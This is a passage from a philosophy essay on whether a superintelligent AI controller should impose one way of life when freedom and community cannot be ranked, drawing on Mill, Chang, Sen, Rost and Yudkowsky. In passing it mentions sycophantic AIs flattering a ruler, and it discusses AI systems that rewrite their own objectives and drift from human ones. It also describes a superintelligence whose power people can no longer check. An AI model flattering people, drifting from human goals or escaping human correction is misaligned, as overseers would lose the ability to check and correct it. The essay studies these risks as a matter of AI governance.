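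These benefits are easy to confuse. In the example with weights from 1/3 to 1/2, putting everyone in the close-knit society gives the highest average result, about 5.58 points. Putting half the people in each society lowers the average to about 5.54 but reduces the worst possible loss. If everyone were in the close-knit society and the correct weight turned out to be 1/2, each person would miss out on the half point by which the free society is better. With people split evenly, the largest average loss per person is a third of a point, which occurs if the correct weight is 1/3. A controller that cares about avoiding large errors might accept the slightly lower average result.

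This hedge works even if nobody ever learns the correct weight, but people can learn from diversity only if the weight is knowable, since otherwise no amount of experience of the two societies would reveal it.

The classic case for learning from diversity comes from Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill argues that whoever silences an opinion assumes that they cannot be wrong, when the opinion may be true. More often, he thinks, two conflicting opinions each hold part of the truth, and people need the unpopular one to supply what the popular one leaves out. In politics, supporters of liberty and of discipline keep each other within reasonable limits. Very few people have minds "sufficiently capacious and impartial" to strike the right balance themselves, so opposing sides have to work it out by struggle.

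Mill extends the argument from opinions to ways of life. He thinks that while people are imperfect, there should be "different experiments of living", so that anyone who wants to can test the worth of a way of life by trying it. The free and close-knit societies could be two such experiments, and people who had grown up in one could see what the other did better.

A more recent version, Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* (2026), discusses how many people should hold power after AI has transformed the world. One of its models divides powerholders into three groups. "Bodhisattvas" are strongly motivated to pursue the correct values and want vast resources to do so. "Rivals" want the same resources for something incompatible. "Easygoers" care mostly about what happens nearby and leave distant galaxies to whoever wants them. If B is the number of bodhisattvas and R the number of rivals,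 the future achieves B/(B + R) of its possible value.

Suppose one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a rival. A single randomly chosen powerholder would almost certainly be an easygoer, so the average value achieved would be only about 0.01 per cent of what is possible. The average rises to about 9 per cent with 1,000 powerholders and about 43 per cent with 10,000, but it can't exceed 50 per cent because rivals are as common as bodhisattvas.

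Forethought describes other benefits. Powerholders who disagree may challenge each other's values, whereas a lone ruler may hear only from flatterers and sycophantic AIs. Most of this benefit probably comes from going from one powerholder to between ten and a hundred. People with unusual values can also develop the best case for those values and show others something they had missed. And a larger group can pay for goods that everyone values a little. If each person thinks a dollar spent on such a good is worth a thousandth of a dollar spent on a personal project, at least a thousand people must contribute before the deal benefits any of them.

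Diversity also has drawbacks. It makes conflict more likely and coordination harder, and a larger group is more likely to include a "destroyer", someone willing to ruin the future for everyone. Forethought thinks it fairly unlikely that one person could do this. If one person could, and between one in 10,000 and one in 100 million people were destroyers, adding powerholders to the three-group model would stop helping at about 10,000. Overall, the best number of powerholders in the models is between 10,000 and a million. Forethought cautions that these figures depend heavily on guesses, and suspects that the best number is higher.

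These models measure how many people hold power, not how many ways of life exist. A controller could preserve both the free and the close-knit society while keeping all the power itself. People could then learn by comparing the two societies, but nobody could stop the controller from ending one.

### Why the hedge weakens as knowledge grows

Mill expected the need for diversity of opinion to shrink. As people improve, he writes, more truths will go undisputed, and we can almost measure human well-being by how many important truths are no longer disputed. He thought this narrowing of opinion both inevitable and indispensable. The drawback is that people who never have to defend a belief stop understanding it, so he wanted teachers to find a substitute for real opponents, as Socrates did by questioning people who thought they knew what they meant.

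Baltzly contrasts the pluralist's case for liberty with one Mill makes in some passages, where he values liberty as a way of reaching the truth about how to live. The political philosopher John Gray, whom Baltzly quotes, concludes that on Mill's view liberal values "are bound to become obsolete" as people approach agreement. Pluralists think there are several valid ways to live, so they would still see a point in diversity after inquiry ended.

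A superintelligence could bring that end much closer. It might have the broad, impartial mind that Mill thought rare, and it would not need rival parties to remind it of neglected truths. Forethought imagines "superreflectors", powerholders who tell their AIs to make the best case for every known human value system and to invent millions of new ones. One such person would achieve everything that a large group of people championing unusual values could, and perhaps more.

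The same change occurs in the model of bodhisattvas and rivals. If people knew that a single controller had the correct values, that controller would achieve all the possible value, and adding one rival with equal resources would halve it. Diversity would then sacrifice value to guard against an error that the controller would not make.

Another of Mill's arguments does not depend on ignorance. He grants that someone might be "guided in some good path" without using her own judgment, but thinks she would be worth less as a human being. He also says it would be a considerable loss to replace people with machines that could build houses and fight battles. On this view, choosing for oneself has value even under perfect guidance. But if the ranking is discoverable, a controller that knew it would know how much this is worth, and might conclude that it should leave people to choose. The argument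 then supports a prediction about what a wise controller would do more than it supports doubt about the controller's wisdom.

### Why the hedge still matters when nobody can check

All this assumes people know that the controller has moral knowledge. Mill held that we can rely on human judgment "only when the means of setting it right are kept constantly at hand". He thought even Newton's physics would deserve less confidence if nobody were allowed to question it. Mill was writing about human minds, and a superintelligence might become wise without hearing critics. But the people deciding whether to trust it would still be human, and they would need some way to find out whether it had gone wrong.

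Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that the usual ways of finding out depend on rulers and ruled having roughly similar intelligence. Citizens have to be able to follow the reasons a government offers and recognise when it interferes with them arbitrarily. On Raz's theory, an authority is legitimate if following it helps people do what they already have reason to do. They don't need to understand its reasoning as long as they can assess its record, but they may be unable to do even that if the authority is far more intelligent than they are.

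With ordinary institutions, one check can make up for another. Most people can't follow a central bank's models, but they notice rising prices, and a legislature can change the bank's powers. Rost thinks that under a superintelligence the checks would weaken together, because each depends on people's ability to oversee the superintelligence. So it could know how much weight freedom should get, while people had no good way to tell it apart from a superintelligence that was confidently wrong.

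As long as people are in that position, they have to treat the controller as a possible rival. Suppose they think its values are equally likely to be correct or to be incompatible with the correct ones. On Forethought's formula, it would achieve half the possible value on average, and so would a thousand independent powerholders with the same odds. But the thousand would almost certainly achieve close to half, whereas the single controller would achieve all of it or none. Since a lasting controller could prevent anyone from correcting its mistakes, people have good reason to avoid that gamble.

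Keeping several societies also preserves a check that requires less understanding than the ones Rost discusses. Someone who can't follow a superintelligence's argument for the close-knit society can still visit its villages, talk to people who left, and compare their lives with hers. She could discover that the society is much worse than the controller claimed, though not whether the correct weight was 0.4 or 0.45. The check would fail if the controller decided what she saw or whether she could leave, so other people would need enough power of their own to keep the borders open.

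## What a controller could do if it knew there was no ranking

A controller that knew societies C and D had no ranking would still have to decide what to do. C scores 7 for freedom and 4 for community, D scores 4 and 7, and neither is better when every weight on freedom from 0.45 to 0.55 is acceptable. Doing nothing would also be a decision, because it would leave people in whichever society they already had.

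### Rules for choosing without a ranking

Optimizing, the strictest of the usual rules, requires a chooser to take an option that is at least as good as every alternative. Neither C nor D meets this requirement, so leaving people in C breaks the rule just as moving them there does. But the rule would also forbid people to choose either society by vote, and it would forbid Raz's musician to take up either career. Because it rules out all of these choices, breaking it doesn't show that the controller in particular has done something wrong.

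The economist Amartya Sen defended a more permissive rule, maximizing, which allows any option that no alternative beats. Both C and D pass this test. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), he points out that people may have to choose even if they have not finished judging the options. Raz similarly held that someone with good reasons for each of two incommensurable options acts on good reasons whichever she takes.

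The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two other rules. Satisficing allows a chooser to take something good enough even when something better is available, so the controller could build either C or D, since both are decent places to live. Chang's comparativism requires some positive relation between the options. Under this rule, the controller may build either if C and D are on a par, but neither choice is justified if they are incomparable.

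Most of these rules let the controller pick either society, as long as it does not claim that the other is worth less. A pluralist who still objects has to explain what is wrong with picking this way.

### Permitted choices that add up to a loss

Choosing more than once creates a problem for the controller, which Parfit's imprecise equality also raised. Suppose the controller replaces C with a close-knit society scoring 3.8 and 6.8, and some years later replaces that society with a free one scoring 6.8 and 3.8.

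| Society | Total if the weight on freedom is 0.45 | Total if it is 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| C (7, 4) | 5.35 | 5.65 |
| Close-knit replacement (3.8, 6.8) | 5.45 | 5.15 |
| Free replacement (6.8, 3.8) | 5.15 | 5.45 |

The close-knit replacement is better than C at one end of the range of weights and worse at the other, so maximizing permits the first change. It permits the second change for the same reason. But the final society has less freedom and less community than C, so it is worse at every weight. If the controller made the same two changes ten times, maximizing would permit all twenty, and the scores would fall from 7 and 4 to 5 and 2.

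The controller could prevent this by using a single weight. At a weight of 0.5, C totals 5.5 and the others 5.3, so the controller would never leave C. At 0.46, it would move to the close-knit replacement and stay there. But a controller that applied one weight to everyone would be a value-setter, even if it admitted that the weight was arbitrary.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Broome's view is that someone who chooses law over music has also chosen law over any less successful career in music, so she should refuse such a career if she is offered it later. She may change her mind if she repudiates her earlier choice. Broome finds the switch puzzling only if she endorses both decisions at once. A controller could follow this advice without a weight. It would treat leaving C as a decision against everything worse than C, and would refuse the free replacement.

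This requires only a memory of past choices, but it has odd results. People who had always lived in the close-knit replacement could move on to the free one, while people who had once lived in C could not, even if both groups now lived the same way. Repudiating a past choice is also easier to accept within one person's life, because a lawyer who decides that she should have stayed in music bears most of the loss herself, whereas when a controller disowns a decision, the loss falls on the people it moved.

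Constant switching is also unwise for ordinary reasons. A career usually goes well only if the person keeps at it, and a close-knit community may take generations to build. A superintelligence would know this and could foresee the whole sequence of choices. The objection from repeated picking is therefore a good one against a careless controller, but not against one that picks once and keeps to its choice.

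A puzzle by the philosopher Caspar Hare shows that chance can cause trouble even in a single choice. Suppose a good harvest and a bad one are equally likely. The first policy produces an improved C, scoring 7.2 and 4.2, after a good harvest, and an improved D, scoring 4.2 and 7.2, after a bad one. The second produces the original D after a good harvest and the original C after a bad one. Whatever the harvest, the second policy's result is not worse than the first's. Yet the first policy offers the same even chance of a free or a close-knit society, and improves both.

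Hare argues that we should choose the improved pair. The weights model gives the same result, since the first policy averages 5.7 points at every weight and the second averages 5.5. A controller that maximizes should therefore compare whole policies, including their risks and later stages, rather than one outcome at a time.

### Reasons that only the chooser can create

Sen also notes that people's preferences may depend on how a choice comes about, including who makes it. A woman might be glad to live in a village she had chosen but resent living there if an official had sent her. If so, a comparison of C and D also has to consider who chooses, because a D that people chose differs from a D that a controller picked for them.

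Chang has a theory of why the chooser matters. She thinks some of a person's reasons come from the facts, such as a job's pay and hours, and she calls these given reasons. When two options are on a par, the given reasons favour neither, but a person can create a further reason, which Chang calls a will-based reason, by committing herself to one of them. Will-based reasons also answer the problem of repeated switching, because someone who has committed herself to music has a reason to stay in it that she lacked before. Raz likewise thought that incommensurable options let people exercise their will instead of only responding to reasons like automatons.

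In a 2026 interview with Cherwell, Oxford's student newspaper, Ruth Chang compares an AI that settles such choices to well-meaning parents who want their child to become a doctor and marry a particular person. Even if their plan is no worse than any other, a child who always follows it becomes the person they wanted and gives up some of her own agency. On this view, a controller that picks D deprives people of the chance to make D the best society for them by committing to it.

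It is controversial whether anyone can create reasons this way. If deciding to do something gave a person a reason to do it, people could justify any whim by deciding to act on it. Chang limits this problem by restricting the power to cases where the given reasons have run out. Laitinen and Sahlgren, in *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices*, compare commitments to promises and contracts, which plainly do create reasons. They add that people can promise to do what they already had enough reason to do, so it is unclear why commitment should work only between options on a par. The comparison is imperfect because a promise, unlike a private commitment, usually gives somebody else a claim.

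Queloz reaches a similar conclusion without claiming that the will creates reasons. He distinguishes two questions that people ask with "What should I do?" One is which action the relevant considerations favour, and an AI might answer it well. The other is whether to act on that answer, which a person must decide once she has heard it. She cannot avoid deciding by resolving always to obey the AI, because she still has to decide when and how to act.

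Queloz thinks that someone choosing between philosophy and consulting may find out what is important to her, and that this feels more like discovering something about herself than like an act of will. Even a nearly omniscient AI could not make that discovery for her. He grants that people would have to make up their own minds even if all values formed a perfect system, but conflicts between values give them more to decide.

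This shows that nobody else can make a person's decisions for her, but a controller need not try to. It can remove options and leave her to decide among the rest, as a government does when it closes a profession. People in D would still decide for themselves how to live there. To object to the controller on these grounds, a pluralist has to add that people should also decide large matters, such as what sort of community they belong to. That claim is plausible, since these matters affect nearly everything else in a life, but it concerns the value of choosing and does not follow from the lack of a ranking.

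Both arguments are also harder to apply to whole societies, because a career belongs mainly to one person, whereas thousands of people share a society. If 60 of 100 villagers commit themselves to close community, it is hard to see how that creates a reason for the other 40, unless the 40 had agreed to be bound by a vote. The arguments work better when both societies exist and each person can choose which to join.

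### Handing hard choices back

In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang proposes that designers build AI systems to recognise hard choices, and in the interview she adds that the systems should present these choices to people. Her workshop draft *Aligning AI with Human Values* (2025) gives the example of a company that uses an AI to rank job candidates. The AI reports that the two best candidates, Arun and Bing, are on a par. Arun is more productive, and Bing is more creative and better in a team.

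The hiring committee then discusses the two candidates. If it commits the company to productivity, it tells the AI to give productivity just enough extra weight to put Arun ahead, and the AI uses that weight for later candidates. The committee may instead drift, which means choosing Arun for good reasons without committing to productivity as a priority. The AI then records the choice but still treats such pairs as hard.

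Chang insists that the commitment must be real. An AI that could predict perfectly what the committee would commit to should still wait for it to commit, because a prediction creates no reasons. If the AI wrongly believes that the committee has committed itself to productivity, it will rank a later candidate first for being slightly more productive, even though that choice is also a hard one given the committee's actual values. A controller that followed the proposal would tell people that C and D were on a par, explain what life in each was like, and leave the decision to them, even if it already knew what they would decide.

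Laitinen and Sahlgren doubt that designers could do this work in advance. A robot that always picks P over R because of its programming does not recognise the choice as hard, and it may face a new hard choice between P and an improved R. They also question whether designers have the authority to commit anyone. Nobody can make a meeting's decisions for it in advance, and someone who rigs a voting machine exercises power without acquiring the voters' right to decide. Robots cannot supply this authority either, because they have no will or personal autonomy that others ought to respect.

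The problem with improved options also arises when people make the commitment themselves. D beats C only if the weight on freedom is below 0.5, so people who commit to D over C narrow their range of weights to between 0.45 and 0.5. If someone then offers them the improved C, which ties with D at a weight of about 0.47, they face a hard choice again. Chang could accept this, since she thinks human values develop through such choices, but a controller would then have to keep consulting people for as long as it ruled.

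Having people step in on hard choices would be slow. Chang accepts that her design may be too inefficient for some purposes, and says that AI is less suitable for a field the more hard choices it contains. Wang replies that people cannot always step in, for example when a car is driving itself. Wang's objection matters less for the choice between C and D, where a controller could easily wait a few years. For small and urgent matters, people might authorise the controller to pick.

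A controller could toss a coin. Chang thinks the relation between the options never makes this permissible in a hard choice, though she allows it when the options are incomparable. On her view, a controller could toss a coin between two incomparable societies but not between two that are on a par, a difference that would hardly matter to people who lost their homes. Wang thinks a coin toss is fine for choosing between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona but often unfitting for a choice like that of Sartre's student. Laitinen and Sahlgren raise the possibility that a robot could treat the options in a hard choice as good enough and toss a coin. A coin toss seems more likely to be objectionable because the stakes are high than because the options are on a par.

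A controller might instead try to settle the choice by deliberating, as people do. Wang calls the obstacle to this the resolution problem. In Wang's sense, an agent resolves a hard choice only if its deliberation changes the agent itself and gives it a preference it didn't have before. Sartre's student, for example, might reconsider what matters to him and become someone who prefers to fight. Wang argues that no known technology lets AI agents revise their objectives in this way. Some systems adjust their own goals, but they do so under higher-level rules that people wrote for their own purposes.

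This limit might not apply to a superintelligence that could redesign itself. It could come to prefer D, and perhaps commit itself to D as Chang describes. But the controller's preference would not make D best for the people who had to live there. Wang does not reach a verdict, but warns that objectives an AI can rewrite may drift from human ones and become harder to track. On the other hand, a coin toss partly breaks the link between an agent's character and its act, so anyone who wants AI systems to answer for their hard choices has some reason to want them to resolve those choices rather than toss a coin.

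### One choice for everyone

Even a controller that picks once, and admits that it is picking, removes a society that was not worse than the one it keeps. The weights model does not show that keeping both would be better. The average is 5.5 at every weight if half the people live in C and half in D, and it ranges from 5.35 to 5.65, depending on the weight, if everyone lives in C. The mixed arrangement is therefore unranked against C alone.

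The case for keeping both societies depends on who lives in each. Suppose half the people give freedom a weight of 0.55, the other half give it 0.45, and both weights are reasonable. The table shows how each group rates its own society.

| Arrangement | Rating by people with a weight of 0.55 | Rating by people with a weight of 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in C | 5.65 | 5.35 |
| Everyone in D | 5.35 | 5.65 |
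| Each person chooses | 5.65 | 5.65 |

If the controller put everyone in the same society, whichever it picked, half of them would do worse by their own ranking than if they had chosen for themselves, and nobody would do better. The controller can't reply that this half are mistaken, because it knows they are not. This seems to be the best argument against picking one society for all. It assumes that people have a claim to live by their own reasonable rankings, which is a moral premise of the kind that premise 4 needs.

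A controller that knew pluralism was true could keep both societies going, stop either from conquering the other, and help people move between them. It would then not be a value-setter, so the objection from incommensurable goods would not apply to it. Its knowledge of value would be useful, because it would know which ways of life deserved protection and which were simply worse.

The controller would still have to settle some questions about these goods. If anyone may leave D at any time, its members' obligations to each other weaken, and people who wanted a community with stronger obligations can't have one. If D may keep members who want to leave, the controller has let community outweigh their freedom. Letting each community write its own rules does not avoid the problem, because children grow up under rules they did not choose. There may be good reasons to protect a right to leave, but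 a controller that enforces it everywhere has partly ranked the two goods, though far less extensively than if it decided how everybody lives.

Other questions need one answer for everyone, such as whether people should settle other planets or how warm the Earth should be. If the options are unranked, some people's reasonable preferences will go unmet, and even a controller that protects plurality cannot prevent that. The controller could put the question to a vote. The losers would lose just as much as if the controller had chosen, but they would have taken part in the decision, which is the kind of difference in process that Sen had in mind.

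Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, proposed a different design in the 2004 essay *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. An AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be and had grown up further together. It would act where these informed wishes agreed. Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to require more agreement before it narrowed humanity's range of futures, and putting everyone in D would narrow it greatly. If well-informed people still gave freedom weights from 0.45 to 0.55, their wishes would divide between C and D, and the AI should impose neither, though these people might well agree on keeping both.

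But informed wishes could agree even when there was no ranking. People who had grown up further together might all give freedom a weight of 0.46 because of that shared history, not because 0.46 was correct. The AI would then have grounds to build D for everyone, since everyone's better-informed self would prefer it. Chang's point about prediction applies here, though, since the people now alive would not have made the commitment. A more cautious AI could show them the forecast and let them decide whether to follow it.

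The objection from incommensurable goods therefore applies to a value-setter, and to other controllers only so far as they impose one answer where people could have had several. But Estlund's point that knowing better does not give anyone the right to rule applies to every controller. So does a worry that Rost takes from the political philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that people are unfree whenever someone has uncontrolled power to interfere with them, whether or not that person uses it. On that test, even a benevolent superintelligence dominates people who have no effective way to contest its decisions.

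A controller that left C and D to run themselves may not escape the objection, because it could still end either society. Rost notes that local self-government can be valuable even where a higher authority would do a better job, but expects constant pressure to widen the authority of an AI that is better than any human institution at every task.
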